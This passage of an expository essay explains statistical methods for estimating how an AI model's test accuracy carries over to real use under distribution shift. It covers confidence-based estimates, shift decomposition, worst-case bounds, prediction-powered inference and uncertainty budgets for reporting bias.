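The estimate can also be badly wrong if cases with the same outcome look different from before. Suppose the clinic has an older scanner, and the system now flags 30% of healthy patients. It flags 33% of patients overall, so the method gives an estimate of 18.6% for the share who are ill and 81.9% for accuracy. In fact 5% are ill and accuracy has fallen to 71%. Rabanser and colleagues found that comparing the model's outputs on the original and new data detects many kinds of shift, even when cases with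 the same outcome look different, but calculating a shift's effect is much harder than detecting it.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method that needs no weights. The evaluator finds the confidence threshold for which the share of test answers above it equals the model's test accuracy. If the model gets 88% of test items right and is more than 70% confident in 88% of its test answers, the threshold is 70%. If it is more than 70% confident in only 79% of its live answers, its estimated live accuracy is 79%.

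Garg and colleagues compared ATC with two simpler methods on images and text. One uses the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy. The other trains the same model twice and uses the share of cases on which the two copies disagree as the estimated error rate. The table gives the average error of each method's estimates in percentage points.

| Live data | ATC | Average confidence | Disagreement |
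|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new photographs | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Satellite images, later years | 2.7 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| Online comments | 7.1 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 4.2 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new kinds | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three methods throughout, and on the new ImageNet photographs it was nearly as accurate as grading the model's answers. But it was off by 11 points on new kinds of living things, and by 18 on new kinds of objects in a similar test. Models are often confidently wrong about things they have never seen, so the share of answers above the threshold that worked on the original test no longer matches the share that are correct.

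Garg and colleagues proved that, in a simplified problem with one reliable feature and one misleading feature, ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the misleading feature changes. If the reliable feature becomes weaker, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

Later work trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tested this on US census data. For each state, it trained one model to predict income and another to predict that model's errors, both on 2014 data, then monitored them in other states and years. It reports that the method detected harmful shifts well in these tests. The second model can still miss a shift that causes kinds of errors it has not learned to recognise.

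### Why no method works for every shift

A method that estimates accuracy from only the old labels, the live inputs and the model's outputs cannot detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs and outputs stay the same. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests to an assistant are about a tax allowance, and the assistant answers all 100 correctly and gets 900 right in total. If the allowance changes but the questions, the answers and the assistant's confidence do not, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The method must give the same estimate whether or not the allowance changes, so it will be at least five percentage points off in one of the two cases.

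Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary model, an evaluator can determine live accuracy without live labels only by making assumptions that fix how likely each answer is to be right for each live input. Knowing that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift isn't enough, because the same data can fit both.

In the disease example, suppose the system's only input is a sign that 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have. The system flags everyone with the sign, and 23.5% of patients at the clinic have it. Under label shift, the 90% and 20% rates still hold, so 5% of the clinic's patients are ill and the system is right 80.5% of the time. Under covariate shift, the probability of illness is the same as in the test, 82% for patients with the sign and 11% for those without it, so 28% of the clinic's patients are ill and the system is right 87.2% of the time. Diagnosing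 50 randomly chosen patients would probably show which shift occurred, since about 14 would be ill under covariate shift and two or three under label shift.

### Splitting a gap with a few live labels

Once evaluators have some labels from live use, they can investigate why accuracy changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the change into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and answers. The relation in the test can be compared with the relation in use only on kinds of case that occur in both, so the method constructs a shared mix of cases. A kind of case with frequency p in the test and q in use has a frequency in the shared mix proportional to pq/(p + q), which is small whenever either p or q is small.

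In the earlier example, the assistant's accuracy on hard requests falls from 60% in the test to 50% in use, while hard requests rise from 20% to 50% of the total. The shared mix is 68% easy and 32% hard. The evaluator then changes one factor at a time.

| Accuracy on each kind of request | Mix of requests | Overall accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test | Test | 88.0% | |
| As in the test | Shared | 83.9% | 4.1 points |
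| As in use | Shared | 80.7% | 3.2 points |
| As in use | Live | 72.5% | 8.2 points |

The changed mix accounts for 12.3 points of the drop (4.1 + 8.2), and the worse answers account for 3.2. The two earlier ways of splitting the drop attributed 10.5 and 13.5 points to the mix, so 12.3 falls between them. However, the definition of the shared mix is still a convention, and Cai and colleagues list other reasonable definitions. In practice, the weights come from a classifier that distinguishes test data from live data.

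Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. Adding education to the data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

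In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and the method correctly identified the inputs as the cause. Reweighting the data raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. When the data contained nobody over 25, reweighting was impossible, and only collecting data on older people helped.

Causes with small effects are hard to measure with few labels. With 200 live labels, the margin of error for an accuracy of 72.5% is about 6 points, so the 3.2 points in the example could not be distinguished from sampling error. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives a more detailed breakdown with confidence intervals, but it too needs the two sets of cases to overlap, and it can't analyse images or text without reducing them to a few features.

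### Which cause dominates in tabular data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) applied this method to five datasets on US residents, traffic accidents and taxi journeys. It examined 169 pairs of places or periods between which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. The changed relation between inputs and labels explained more than half the drop in most of these pairs (80% according to the paper's introduction, 87.2% according to its results).

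A model that predicts income scored 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico than in California, and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes accounted for 89% of that drop. For a model that predicts health insurance coverage, such a change accounted for only 13% of a 6.4-point drop between 2010 and 2017. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the study revised in 2025, reached the same overall conclusion with eight datasets and 172 pairs. It also found that training methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

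These results weaken the case for importance weighting, which assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. But the percentages describe large drops in a handful of datasets, most of them between places, not shifts in general. They also depend on which features the data include. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause most of the changes in the relation, as education did in Maryland. If those features were recorded, some of the same drops would count as changes in the inputs.

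Both *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) and Liu and colleagues suggest that changed inputs matter more for images, because people label the same picture in much the same way wherever it comes from. That is plausible, but neither study measured it.

Evaluators can also use the method to decide which new labels to collect. When Liu and colleagues compared California with Puerto Rico, they found that the relation differed most for graduates working in business and education, so labels for those people would be the most informative.

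### Bounding the effect of unobserved differences in text

To weight a test made of text, an evaluator first has to turn each item into a list of numbers. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this leaves out facts that are not in the text, such as who wrote it, and details that the numbers fail to capture. If the missing information differs between the test and live data and also affects performance, the weighted score is biased. They show that the bias is at most

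ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

An evaluator can estimate σ, the root mean square error in predicting the model's failures from the recorded features, and ν, the root mean square of the weights. The other three quantities describe the missing information, and the evaluator has to assume their values. C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in failures that the missing information would explain, C_D² is the proportion by which it would increase the average squared weight, and ρ measures how closely its effects on failures and on weights are correlated.

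The earlier example with two kinds of hard request illustrates the bound. The assistant gets 80% of moderately hard requests right and 40% of very hard ones, and very hard requests make up half of the hard requests in the test but three quarters in use. An evaluator who has recorded only "easy" and "hard" gets a weighted score of 77.5%, but the true score is 72.5%. Here σ is 0.293 and ν is 1.25. For the missing distinction, C_Y is 0.305, C_D is 0.447 and ρ is 1. Multiplying all five gives 0.05, which equals the bias of five percentage points.

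But the evaluator wouldn't know those last three numbers. If the evaluator assumed their product was half its true value, the worst case would be 75%, which is still too high. Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out a known feature and measuring how much it matters, as a guide to how much an unknown one might. The bound also requires that every kind of live case could have appeared in the test, which rules out questions about a law passed since the test was made.

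In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 attempted problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and from two altered versions of it. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the reasoning a problem requires. Standard weighting, combined with a model that predicts GPT-4.1's errors, gave overly optimistic estimates for both altered versions, and more so for the one that changes the reasoning.

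Lin and colleagues then increased the assumed strength of the missing information until the worst case matched the true performance. The changed reasoning required a much greater strength. This is a sensible way to measure what the features missed, but it is weak evidence that the bound would have worked as a forecast, because they needed the true performance to choose the strength. GPT-4.1 had also probably seen the original problems in training, and that difference would not appear in any description of the text.

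Training models to do well in the worst case also helped up to a point, after which assuming that missing information had a stronger effect made the models less accurate. The best assumed strength was much higher for sentences grouped by the emotion their writers intended, which readers can't observe directly, than for a move between two social media sites with similar users.

### Accuracy on the line

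A simpler way to predict live performance is to assume that models with better test scores also do better after a shift. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on the original test set against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often fall close to a straight line. This pattern, known as accuracy on the line, was clear in the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, found a similar trend for 19 kinds of model on 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmissions or who votes. The correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.81. However, the drops in accuracy for a well-tuned standard model ranged from 1 to 34 points, so a test score alone was a poor guide to accuracy after the shift. The test score and the change in how common each outcome was together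 explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift, although an evaluator without labels for live data would have to estimate that change.

Liu and colleagues found much weaker trends when they looked at one shift at a time. They compared 22 training methods with 200 settings each. For traffic accidents in California and Oregon, accuracy before the shift explained only 4% of the variation in accuracy after it. For income in California and Puerto Rico it explained 19%, but when they changed only the mix of ages, it explained 84%. The two studies are compatible, because a trend across 15 different tasks partly reflects how easy tasks tend to stay easy. Someone choosing between models for a single task needs the trend within that task, which seems reliable mainly when the inputs have changed but their relation to the answers hasn't.

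Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo have argued that the pattern Salaudeen found earlier, the same ranking of models on ImageNet and ImageNot, can give false reassurance. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes their example of X-rays showing a collapsed lung. Many of the patients had already had a chest tube inserted as treatment. A model that detects the tube can outscore one that detects the collapse itself, and then miss the condition in untreated patients. Salaudeen and Koyejo conclude that a benchmark on which the pattern holds can't show whether a model relies on such misleading clues, and they found the pattern in many popular image benchmarks.

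Even where the pattern holds, an evaluator needs labels for live data to find the line's slope and height, which differed between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

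## Uncertainty statements that include bias

An evaluator who suspects a bias but can't measure it exactly can still widen the stated uncertainty to allow for it. Researchers in other fields have often failed to do this, and their stated uncertainty proved too small once the truth or a better measurement became known.

### How often stated intervals have missed

Three large comparisons record such misses. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, it divides the difference by their combined standard uncertainty. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compares 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 US state-level races with the results. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von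 Glasenapp, 2025) compares German surveys from 2021 and 2022 with the official COVID-19 vaccination rate.

| What missed | Expected share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of measurements more than two standard uncertainties apart: physical constants | 4.6% | 22% |
| The same: medical studies | 4.6% | 18% |
| The same: laboratories measuring the same thing | 4.6% | 35% |
| 95% intervals of polls: Senate | 5% | 27% |
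| The same: governor | 5% | 26% |
| The same: president | 5% | 12% |
| Intervals of German surveys: ages 18–59 | 5% | 85% (29 of 34) |
| The same: ages 60 and over | 5% | 74% (37 of 50) |

The result for physical constants confirms a much older one. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, counted how often a new measurement fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, this happened 10% to 40% of the time, compared with the 2% expected if the new measurement had no error of its own. Bailey found that new measurements of constants are typically 1.8 times as precise as the best earlier one. Allowing for that error would raise the expected share to about 4%, still far below the observed share.

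Measurements that agree with each other can share an error. According to *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 km/s below today's, and some physicists proposed that the speed was changing. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time agree better than those published years apart. The differences between measurements therefore probably understate how far they are from the truth.

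The polls' root mean squared error was about 3.5 percentage points, twice what most stated margins imply. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated that polls for a given race shared a bias averaging 2.1 points for the Senate, 2.3 for governor and 1.2 for president. Averaging many polls doesn't remove this bias, because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote.

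"Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls" proposes that pollsters widen their margins of error to include the average bias and extra variance of polls in past elections. For Senate polls, the root mean squared error was 3.7 points, compared with 2.0 for a simple random sample, so the margin should have been about 7 points instead of 4. An AI evaluator could do the same. Suppose scores on earlier tests differed from accuracy in use by a root mean square of 3 points, not counting sampling error. For a score of 88% on 1,000 items, the total standard error would be √(1.03² + 3²), or 3.2 points, and the margin would grow from 2.0 points to 6.2.

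Few AI evaluators have such a record, and the German surveys show how relying on one could mislead them. Among people aged 18 to 59, seven of the eight early surveys underestimated vaccination, with a typical error of 2.6 points. From July 2021, 23 of 26 overestimated it, with a typical error of 10.8 points. Correcting the later surveys for the earlier bias would have raised estimates that were mostly too high already. Von Glasenapp suggests that early surveys missed the priority groups who had been offered the vaccine, while later respondents were more willing than average to be vaccinated or falsely said that they had been.

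The official rate may be too low because some doctors' reports were incomplete. That could explain part of the later overestimates, but a higher official rate would make most of the early errors larger.

### Worst-case bounds

Evaluators without a record of past errors can start by calculating the lowest and highest accuracy consistent with the data. Suppose graders could mark only 900 of a test's 1,000 cases, and the model got 810 of those right, a score of 90%. Its accuracy on the whole test would be 81% if it got the other 100 all wrong, and 91% if it got them all right. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called worst-case bounds, for data with missing outcomes.

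If the 900 grades are correct, the true figure for these 1,000 cases must be in that range. If the cases are a random sample from a larger population, each end also has sampling error, which widens the range to about 79% to 93%. A larger test would reduce the sampling error but not the ten points between the original ends, which depend only on the share of cases without a grade.

Assumptions can narrow the range, and the evaluator should state them so that readers can reject the ones they don't believe.

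| Assumption about the 100 ungraded cases | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 81% to 91% |
| The model does no better on them than on the graded cases | 81% to 90% |
| It also gets at least half of them right | 86% to 90% |
| It does equally well on both | 90% |

The second row would be reasonable if the ungraded cases were runs that hit a time limit, since those tasks tend to be harder. An evaluator who reports 90% and leaves them out is assuming the last row. Grading some of the ungraded cases is better than any of these assumptions. If graders check 50 of the 100 and find 30 right, the range without assumptions shrinks to between 84% and 89%. If they picked the 50 at random, the best estimate is 87%.

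The same reasoning applies to wrong answer keys. If 6% of the keys are wrong but nobody knows which, a model that scores 88% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 82% to 94%. It would be 82% if the model matched every wrong key, and 94% if it answered all of those items correctly and was marked wrong. For distribution shift, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. If a third of users' requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the model gets 88% of the others right, its accuracy in use could be anything from 59% to 92%. The test results alone can't narrow that range, so a company choosing a model will need to make further assumptions or collect more data.

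### Tipping-point analysis

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a bias could change the conclusion. In a tipping-point analysis, the evaluator calculates how large the bias would have to be to overturn it. The study described earlier, on racial bias in arrest records, used this approach.

Suppose one model scores 88% and another 85% on the same 1,000 items, and the margin of error on the difference is 2.1 points. A bias of 0.9 points in favour of the first model is enough to make the result inconclusive, because the corrected interval then includes zero. If the bias is more than 3 points, the second model is actually better.

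Next, the evaluator translates the 3 points into something they can check. Suppose 80% of the test items are easy and 20% are hard. The first model gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, and the second gets 90% and 65%. The first model's lead shrinks as hard requests become more common, and it disappears when they make up half of the total. A rough estimate of the mix in use can therefore be enough. If a quick look at users' requests shows that about a third are hard, the first model still ranks higher, as long as both models do as well on each kind of request as they did in the test.

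A tipping point can also show which error to look for. Suppose an AI judge gave the two scores, passing 90% of the second model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The second model's true accuracy is then 92.9%. The two models would be equally accurate if the judge passed 93.2% of the first model's correct answers instead of 90%. If the judge were instead too lenient with the first model's wrong answers, it would have to pass 62% of them, rather than 20%, to have the same effect. Leniency towards wrong answers has little effect because there are so few of them. The evaluator should therefore check whether the judge fails correct answers from both models equally often. To measure that difference to within 3.2 points, people would have to grade nearly 600 correct answers from each model.

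The method gives the size of the bias that would change the result, but somebody still has to judge whether a bias of that size is plausible. It also usually considers one bias at a time, although several small biases in the same direction could together change the result.

### Prediction-powered inference

When careful grading is possible but expensive, prediction-powered inference can measure a grader's bias and remove it. The evaluator has a cheap grader, such as an AI judge, mark all N answers, and has experts mark a random n of them as well. Then

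estimate = average cheap grade on all N answers + average of (careful grade − cheap grade) on the n answers.

The first term is precise but biased, and the second estimates the bias. Approximately, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the cheap grades / N + variance of the differences / n).

Suppose a judge passes 84% of 10,000 answers, and experts regrade a random 400. They fail 40 answers that the judge passed and pass 12 that it failed. The average difference is (12 − 40)/400, or −7 points, so the corrected pass rate is 77%. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, compared with 4.1 if the evaluator had used only the experts' 400 grades. Adding the judge's marks therefore reduces the margin about as much as another 150 expert grades would. If the judge had disagreed with the experts on only 8 of the 400 answers, the margin would be about 1.6 points.

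The correction for model judges described earlier assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration sample and the test. Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption because experts grade a random part of the test. If the judge is very poor, the differences between its grades and the experts' can vary more than the experts' grades do, and the estimate is then less precise than one based on the experts' grades alone. Refinements of the method give the judge's grades less weight in that case.

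The method gives a biased estimate if the expert-graded subset comes from the wrong population. Suppose half of the 10,000 answers are in English and half in Hindi, and the experts grade only English ones. If the judge is 7 points too lenient in English and 15 in Hindi, the right correction is −11 points and the true rate is 73%. The evaluator would report 77%, with an interval of 73.5% to 80.5%, which just misses the true rate. Even with a random subset, the estimate would be biased if the 10,000 answers were unlike the ones users see, or if the experts all made the same mistake.

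### Uncertainty budgets

Metrologists, who study measurement, list every source of error in an uncertainty budget and give each one a standard uncertainty, the equivalent of a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation estimates this from the spread of repeated measurements, and a Type B evaluation from anything else, such as an instrument's specifications or an expert's judgement. The metrologist corrects for known biases, then combines the standard uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

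The invented budget below is for the score of 88% on 1,000 items.

| Source of error | Basis | Correction | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | 1,000 items (Type A) | 0 | 1.0 points |
| Wrong answer keys | Random audit of 200 items: 5 marks wrongly lost, 1 wrongly gained (Type A) | +2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Wording of prompts | Ten versions, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between them (Type A) | 0 | 0.8 points |
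| Difference between the items and users' requests | Judgement: up to 5 points either way, all equally plausible (Type B) | 0 | 2.9 points |

The last figure is 5/√3, the standard deviation of a quantity equally likely to be anywhere within 5 points of zero. The combined standard uncertainty is 3.4 points, so the result is 90%, with a range of about 83% to 97%.

A budget like this helps the evaluator decide what to do next. A test four times as long would cut the margin only from 6.6 points to 6.4. If the evaluator studied users' requests and could narrow the uncertainty from distribution shift to 2 points either way, the margin would fall to 4.2.

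Some of the arithmetic used in uncertainty statements suits AI tests badly. Adding squares assumes that the errors are independent. Two independent errors of 3 points combine to 4.2, but they combine to 6 if the same cause pushes both in the same direction. Some biases also go mainly in one direction. Training on the test items is much more likely to raise a score than to lower it, so a symmetrical range around zero describes that bias poorly.

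Metrologists' own uncertainty statements have a mixed record. In official comparisons of measurement standards between national laboratories, Bailey found that 23% of pairs differed by more than two standard uncertainties. When the six most active laboratories measured physical standards such as mass and length, large disagreements were not much more common than a normal distribution predicts. In chemical analysis, such as measuring mercury in salmon, the same laboratories had far more large disagreements than predicted. AI tests seem more like chemical analysis, because the things being measured vary and nobody has a complete model of what affects the result.

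An uncertainty budget also can't include a source of error that nobody has thought of. Physicists at the LEP particle collider near Geneva didn't consider passing trains for the first five years, although leakage currents from the trains flowed through the vacuum pipe and disturbed the magnets. In 1996 a German national laboratory published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but wrong assumption about its apparatus.

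Metrologists have begun to work on AI tests. Schwartz and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, report that they are developing methods to calibrate AI systems and to calculate how uncertainties combine, but think much remains to be done. NIST lists capturing and combining measurement uncertainty among the features still in development in its pilot programme for evaluating AI.

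### Official guidance

Official guidance on AI evaluation is recent and covers sampling error in more detail than bias. In January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on a draft of its recommended practices (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Following the draft is voluntary, and one of its three sections is about analysing and reporting results.

In its February report on statistical models, NIST asks evaluators to say which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions. The report also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and they often gave narrower intervals than the usual methods. The difficulty estimates can also help identify faulty questions, but a wrong answer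 key biases these models' estimates as it does a plain average.

In February, the international network of government evaluators, which has members from nine countries and the European Union, published a list of agreed practices and open questions (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). The network's fuller guide, published in July, deals with bias more directly. It recommends checking automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample, and making test conditions resemble real use as far as is practical. An evaluator who uses a random sample for the first recommendation has the data for prediction-powered inference. The guide doesn't cover the interpretation of results, so it doesn't explain how to widen an interval to account for a known bias.

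The same guide notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that their results hold outside the test. A developer could try to meet that requirement with a bias range or an argument in words.

### The objection that bias ranges are subjective

Two competent evaluators can follow the same procedure and get the same confidence interval, but still disagree about whether distribution shift could lower the score by 2 points or 10. A developer whose model scored badly could also pick a range for this effect wide enough to excuse the result. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) describes a related dilemma in physics between safety and precision. A wide interval is safer because it is more likely to contain the true value, but it locates that value less precisely.

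The usual reply is that leaving the range out is also a subjective choice. An interval based only on sampling error has the right coverage for accuracy in use if the bias is zero, but few evaluators would defend that assumption. The polls and surveys above suggest that zero is usually a poor guess.

Subjective ranges are more likely to be too narrow than too wide, unless the person choosing them has a reason to want a wide one. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside them 20% to 45% of the time, and that experts are often no better. Weather forecasters are an exception, because they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. An evaluator who writes down a range can be checked in the same way once results from use come in. The essay *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that nobody can know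 how good experts' judgement is unless the experts state their confidence explicitly, so that it can be compared with experience.

Evaluators can also make the bias range harder to abuse by setting it before they see any scores, basing it on audits where these exist, and reporting the sampling margin separately so that readers who distrust the evaluators' judgement can ignore the bias range. The same range should apply in both directions and to every model, unless there is evidence that the bias differs. A developer who explains away a score of 78% by allowing for 5 points of bias either way has to accept that a score of 88% on the same test could mean 83%.
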